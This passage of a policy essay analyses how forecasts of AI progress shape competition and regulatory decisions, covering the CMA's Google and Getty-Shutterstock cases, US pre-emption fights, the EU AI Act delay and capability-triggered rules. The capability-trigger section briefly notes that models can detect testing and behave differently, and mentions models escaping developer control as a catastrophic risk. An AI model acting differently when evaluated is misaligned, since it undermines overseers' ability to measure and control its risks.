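Google objects that the CMA designated it for a search activity that does not include chatbots (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens*). It also says chatbots could push rival search engines off the screen. OpenAI supports the proposal but does not want Google to decide which chatbots qualify. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, worries about the ranking. If more than 12 services qualify, the CMA expects to choose five by popularity and seven at random. It would at first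 measure popularity by app downloads, which could favour chatbots that people install for other purposes. On 5 November the CMA was still considering the responses and expected to decide by the end of the year (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

Google argued in 2025 that chatbots compete with its search engine and in 2026 that they are not part of search. Both claims can be true, because a product can take customers from a search engine without being one. The CMA has also shifted its emphasis, from how little people used chatbots for search to how quickly that use was growing. If the CMA's choice screen works, it will help fulfil the forecast that Google used to argue against being designated.

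### Getty and Shutterstock

Getty and Shutterstock announced a $3.7 billion merger in January 2025. Both companies license stock images, which are general-purpose pictures such as a smiling family for an insurance advertisement, and editorial images, which show real events and people in the news. Generative AI can produce stock images on request, but it cannot photograph a real event such as a football match.

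In its initial (Phase 1) review, the CMA was concerned about both. It accepted that generative AI was disrupting the stock image business but had not seen evidence about AI suppliers that would remove its concern, according to Capital Brief's *UK competition watchdog raises concerns over Getty Images Shutterstock merger* (2025). The companies offered to sell Shutterstock's entire editorial business and to cap the published prices of existing stock products on their websites (CMA, *Decision to refer*, 2025). The CMA decided the offer did not resolve its concerns about stock images and began an in-depth (Phase 2) investigation in November 2025.

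The group in charge of that investigation reversed the finding on stock images in February 2026, provisionally concluding that the merger would not harm competition in them. It cited the growing effect of generative AI and well-resourced competitors such as Adobe and Canva, according to Slaughter and May. By then it had gathered evidence from competitors and examined the two companies' internal documents and generative AI products (CMA, *Interim report*, 2026). The CMA also needs stronger evidence of harm at Phase 2 than at Phase 1, so the reversal does not prove that AI-generated pictures had become much stronger competition in four months.

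The group remained concerned about editorial images in the UK. The merged company would have had a share near or above 50%, new competitors were unlikely to appear, and major broadcasters and publishers objected to the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority closes consultation on report* (2026). The companies then made a smaller offer, to sell only Shutterstock's two celebrity picture agencies, Backgrid and Splash, which the group rejected. The agencies mainly sell paparazzi pictures, including some types that Getty does not supply, according to official notes reproduced by Ticker (2026).

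The final report, in May 2026, allowed the merger if Shutterstock sold its whole editorial business, a sale the companies had offered the previous October. Getty called off the deal on 30 June, citing this condition, according to Singh, in *Getty Images scraps $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock over UK scrutiny*. But according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*, the sale process was well advanced, and the merger would still have achieved most of the $150–200 million in annual savings that the companies expected, because these came mainly from stock images. AI had removed the objection to combining the stock image businesses, which made up the larger part of the merger, but the deal failed over editorial content, which AI could not replace.

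Getty's explanation suggests that American antitrust review did not stop the merger. Comparing how officials in the two countries weighed AI-generated images is harder, because American agencies rarely explain why they don't challenge a merger. The CMA published its reasons, which show where it changed its mind.

### Does a duty to forecast lead to better decisions?

The duty to look ahead seems to have led the CMA to gather better evidence about the present. It requested information from 80 companies and other organisations, and commissioned its own research on how people search. It also got ChatGPT usage figures directly from OpenAI, whereas Mehta relied on Google's estimates.

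It is less clear that the forecast itself was any better. In its conclusion about Google, the CMA did not give the probability that chatbots will end the company's dominance, or say how much chatbot use would justify revoking the designation. A critic could reasonably say that nobody can forecast an AI market five years ahead, and that the exercise only makes a guess look official. Events support this criticism. ChatGPT's volume relative to Google's at least doubled in the six months before June 2025, and within a year of the designation the CMA had rewritten its choice-screen proposal because of "rapid developments" in how people search.

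If five-year forecasts are unreliable, designation depends mostly on what the law assumes when the evidence is inconclusive. The CMA's approach assumes that market power will persist, which makes it easy to designate almost any company that has been dominant for a long time. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The UK's new digital markets regime* (2024) raises the related concern that the CMA has so much freedom to define a digital activity that it could designate a company in areas where the company's market power is weak. But the opposite assumption would let a company escape regulation merely by showing that the future is uncertain, which is always true of AI.

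The assumption is easier to defend because the CMA can reverse a designation. In the earlier worked example, waiting was never justified once a regulator could recover a fifth of the cost of intervening by lifting its order later. Google cannot recover what it has already spent on complying, but most of the burden would end with the rules. The CMA can also add requirements one at a time as it learns more, and the designation expires after five years unless the CMA extends it. The process was fairly quick, too. The first requirement took effect less than 17 months after the investigation opened, while the American case took more than five years to produce a judgment in force. (The American government also had to prove that Google had broken the law.)

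The drawback of this flexibility is that Google and its competitors cannot be sure which rules will apply in two years. The CMA also has no fixed deadline before 2030 for checking whether the designation is still justified. A company that believes its market has changed has to persuade the regulator that designated it of that.

The CMA's forecast about AI needed stronger support in Getty's case than in Google's, because a merger is much harder to reverse. The forecast had some of that support, since Adobe and Canva were already in the market and customers would not have had to depend on AI alone.

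## Laws on AI itself, 2025–2026: delay, pre-emption and rules triggered by capability

In the competition cases, officials considered holding back because AI might weaken a dominant firm. Since 2025, legislators have also had to decide whether to hold back rules on AI itself. A forecast of rapid progress can support either choice, because a law passed today may soon be out of date, but a gap in the law may also become more dangerous.

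### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks wanted the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

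The supporters' main argument was that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance and so make it harder for companies to innovate, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports. This had little to do with future technology. It is a good argument for a single federal law, but the House bill did not contain one.

Other arguments did depend on forecasts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium in 2024 as a "learning period", arguing that legislators who act early may regulate problems that never appear and miss the ones that do. The history of the EU's AI Act gives this argument some support. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. But the risk that a law will quickly become outdated can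 also be a reason to make it easy to revise.

Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that heavy regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. That argument justifies the moratorium only if state laws would noticeably slow American developers, Chinese developers would keep up their pace, and the resulting change in the lead would matter. Nobody could estimate even the first effect over ten years, because most of the laws did not exist yet.

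Supporters also cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a model. It is an awkward precedent for a temporary pause, because Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

To satisfy the Senate's budget rules, Cruz replaced the outright ban with conditions on federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but she withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and President Trump signed the bill without it three days later, according to Inside Privacy. Republican opponents had warned about deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings), lost jobs and the rights of state governments, The Markup (2025) reported. Maria Cantwell, Blackburn's Democratic co-sponsor on the amendment, said Congress could not "just run over good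 state consumer protection laws", in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Apart from the warning about jobs, these objections mostly concerned existing laws and harms.

### The executive order against state laws

Congress failed again in late 2025 to pre-empt state AI laws (DLA Piper, *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation*, 2025). On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order against those laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He argued that the country was still in "the earliest days of this technological revolution" and "in a race with adversaries for supremacy within it". He also argued that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups, that some states were regulating beyond their borders, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

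A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with such laws would lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

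The race with China does little to help the government in these lawsuits, because a state does not violate the Constitution merely by slowing an industry down. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado. The department publicly objected that the state was forcing companies to build a political ideology into their products, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI law against xAI until the court rules on the company's request for an injunction, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

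Colorado later revised its law. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer protection law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. PPC Land (2026) reports that the revised Colorado law is a direct target. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether federal law overrides these state laws.

xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" tools, which create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed.

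The Commerce Department missed its deadline of 11 March and had still not published its list when Jenner & Block (2026) wrote about the Colorado case in May. Meanwhile, states considered 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that many of the new proposals are narrower than earlier ones and deal with matters such as children's use of chatbots or employers' use of AI. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has therefore become stronger, and it does not depend on forecasts of AI capabilities.

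Members of Congress have also begun to offer more in return for overriding state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also create federal requirements for developers of frontier models, the most capable models available, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

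By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democratic control of both chambers from January 2027 could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

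The three-year limit is easier to defend than the original ten years. Congress would have to vote again after three years to keep blocking state laws, and by then it would know more about the technology and the federal rules.

### Europe waits for its standards

The EU postponed rules it had already passed. Its AI Act places duties on companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. These companies must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope (2026), which represents leasing companies, they will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028.

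The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026), six days before the old deadline. The EU had separated it from a larger package and rushed it through to beat that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The delay depended very little on what AI might do in future. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs and make European companies more competitive. Unlike the FCC, which waited for a third broadband network, the Commission did not argue that the problem would resolve itself, for example that hiring software would stop discriminating by December 2027.

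The delay still leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's protection for another 16 months. Whether it was justified depends on how much the lack of standards would have added to the cost of complying, and on whether the standards will be ready by the new date.

In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the rules apply a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but the delay will last until December 2027 even if the standards are ready much sooner.

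### The same forecasts as reasons to act

Much of the case for holding back can be turned around:

| Forecast | Reason to hold back | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve very quickly | New rules will soon be obsolete | Harm may arrive before legislators can respond |
| The US and China will compete for the lead | Rules will slow American companies | Powerful models need protection from theft and misuse |
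| AI will bring large benefits | Rules will delay them | A serious accident could cost the public's trust and delay them further |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the argument in the first row to oppose the moratorium. In the *New York Times* in June 2025, he called it "far too blunt an instrument", because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and nobody could say what would happen within ten. Amodei expects faster progress than most supporters of the moratorium do, and he treated that as a reason to oppose it.

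The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in full in January 2025, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities can change suddenly, while good evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave society unprepared or even be too late to prevent harm.

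This is an error-cost problem, but rapid AI development can also reduce the option value of waiting. If researchers need two years to measure a risk and the models change completely every year, the research will always describe models that companies have already replaced. But the same lack of evidence makes it hard to know which regulation would work, so the dilemma is not a general argument for regulation.

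California responded with a law that mostly produces evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of how AI was developing, although he also said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must:

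- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days;
- send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that an AI model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. No model had caused such a disaster when Newsom signed the law, so it rests partly on a forecast. It also rests partly on evidence available at the time, since companies were already testing their models for these abilities and publishing some of the results.

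New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* (2026). Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI safety bill in 2026.

Neither the California nor the New York law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. That makes the modest evidence behind the laws easier to accept, because if the feared abilities never appear, a few very large companies will have written unnecessary reports. The argument that state laws cost companies too much is also weak here, because it is strongest for start-ups. However, a developer can publish an alarming report and still release the model.

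### Access to models before release

The federal government opposed state rules partly because they might slow American companies, but in 2026 it began to involve itself in those companies' model releases. In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

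On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), concludes that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

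The government can move much faster this way than through legislation, which matters if dangerous abilities appear suddenly. But companies cannot plan for unpublished requirements, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

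The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, cited "last week's Fable incident", apparently the order against Anthropic, as proof that the country needs a transparent and legally sound way to deal with the national security risks of advanced AI. It called the Great American AI Act the best federal attempt so far but opposed the current draft, recommending a narrower override of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

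### How a capability trigger works

A rule triggered by capability imposes a duty only when a test shows that a model has a defined ability. Legislators can decide what the duty should be without first agreeing on when, or whether, models will gain that ability.

California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a rough substitute for a test of capability. Developers know how much computing power they have used, so there is little room for dispute about whether a model crosses the threshold. But better methods can make a later model equally capable with less computing power, so the law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

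AI companies already use direct tests in their own safety policies. In May 2025 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4 would help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by participants who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by those who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, though it had not concluded that the model definitely had.

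An invented law about cyberattacks shows how a legislature could use the same method:

1. The law defines the ability as breaking into at least half of a set of realistic, well-defended computer networks without human help.
2. An independent laboratory tests each new frontier model before release and every six months afterwards.
3. If a model scores 50% or more, its developer must limit the riskiest functions to verified security professionals, monitor for misuse and protect the model from theft.
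4. The regulator lifts these duties once ordinary defences have improved enough to stop the model.

The law can fail at the second step if the test is too short. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%. If the laboratory tests it on only 20 networks, it has about a 13% chance of scoring below half by luck, and the duty would then not apply. With 100 networks, the chance falls to about 2%.

A longer test cannot correct for testers who fail to bring out the model's full ability. An attacker may spend months finding the best tools and instructions, while a laboratory has a few weeks. If the laboratory achieves only four-fifths of what an attacker could, the same model will appear to have a success rate of 48%. It will then score below half about 62% of the time on a test of 100 networks, and even more often on a longer one. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave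 differently. A cautious legislature would therefore set the trigger well below the level it considers dangerous.

The model may also cross the threshold between tests, as users give it better tools or its developer updates it. If its success rate rises steadily from 30% to 60% in the six months after release, it will pass 50% after four months, and nobody will notice for another two. Testing every three months with a trigger of 40% would catch the model at 45%, a month before it became dangerous. This still would not cover a model the developer uses only internally, unless the law also required tests before internal use.

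Regulators will face pressure to raise the threshold once a valuable product reaches it. Suppose a new model scores 55% and its developer asks for a threshold of 70%, arguing that the test networks were unrealistically easy. The developer may be right, but the regulator will depend on the company's engineers to find out. The regulator may also worry that a foreign competitor will release a similar model without safeguards. OpenAI's safety policy, revised in April 2025, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor does this.

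A legislature can make such changes harder by fixing the threshold before anyone sees the results, and by applying any increase only to later models. SB 53 takes a weaker approach, letting companies set their own thresholds but requiring them to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to their plans.

### How far forecasters disagree

Capability triggers are attractive partly because expert forecasts differ so much. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

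Ege Erdil, another researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. These forecasts measure somewhat different things, but they have very different implications for a legislature deciding whether it can spend three years on a law.

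In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan dispute how much we can learn about a new capability's effects from the date it arrives. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will change how they work much more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to AI's harms, which would be useful whether AI's effects come quickly or slowly.

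The history of search supports their point about adoption, because people kept using Google while chatbots improved. But forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The AI Futures Project has also had to move its dates earlier. Before the November update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace top AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

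A legislature therefore should not assume that a cautious forecast is one that predicts slow progress, and it does not have to choose a single arrival date. Suppose a dangerous ability is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2040. Safeguards cost $50 million a year, while tests for the ability cost $5 million. Without safeguards, the ability would create a 4% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, an expected loss of $400 million a year.

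If the legislature requires safeguards from 2027 and the ability arrives in 2040, companies will have spent $650 million on protection nobody needed. Testing for the ability over those 13 years would have cost $585 million less, at $65 million. If the ability arrives in 2027 and the tests miss it, each year of delay costs an extra $355 million. If the two dates are equally likely, requiring safeguards only once tests detect the ability is the better choice unless the tests miss it for more than about 20 months. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, that limit falls to less than two months.

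Disagreement about when AI will reach a capability is therefore a good reason to use a rule triggered by that capability, if tests for it are reliable and the possible damage is moderate. If the damage could be enormous, the legislature should worry more about how reliable the tests are than about which forecaster is right.

### Should forecasts of benefit and harm need the same proof?

People who want to hold back often ask for evidence that AI has already caused serious harm, but accept its future benefits on much weaker evidence. Some supporters of regulation do the opposite. A regulator should at least ask both sides how much of what they forecast has already been observed.

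Like the forecast about monopoly, a forecast of harm usually contains several claims. A model must have the dangerous ability, somebody must want to misuse it, existing defences must fail, and the proposed rule must make a difference. For a forecast of lost benefits to be right, the benefit must be real, people must adopt the technology soon enough to enjoy it, and the rule must be what delays it. The claim that a state reporting law will help China win the AI race is weak by this test, because it assumes that a small burden will have a large effect.

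If Kapoor and colleagues are right about adoption, misuse could cause harm before most of the economic benefits arrive. Those benefits would come only after many organisations had changed how they work, whereas a single group of attackers may be enough to cause a disaster. But attackers also face obstacles, and a would-be terrorist may lack the materials or practical skills that a model cannot supply.

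The possibility of irreversible disasters is also a reason to demand less proof of harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should be slower when a technology might do irreversible damage. But losing a benefit can be irreversible too. If a rule delays a cure by two years, patients who die in that time never benefit from it. Irreversibility therefore justifies asking for less proof only after a regulator has looked for irreversible losses from both the technology and the rule.

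It makes more sense to apply the same standard to all evidence and require more evidence for stronger measures. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden and produces information, so a plausible risk may justify it. A ban on releasing a model needs much stronger evidence, and so does a ten-year ban on state laws, which would have prevented states from acting on what they learned. The order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days also needed strong evidence, and the public cannot judge whether the government had it.
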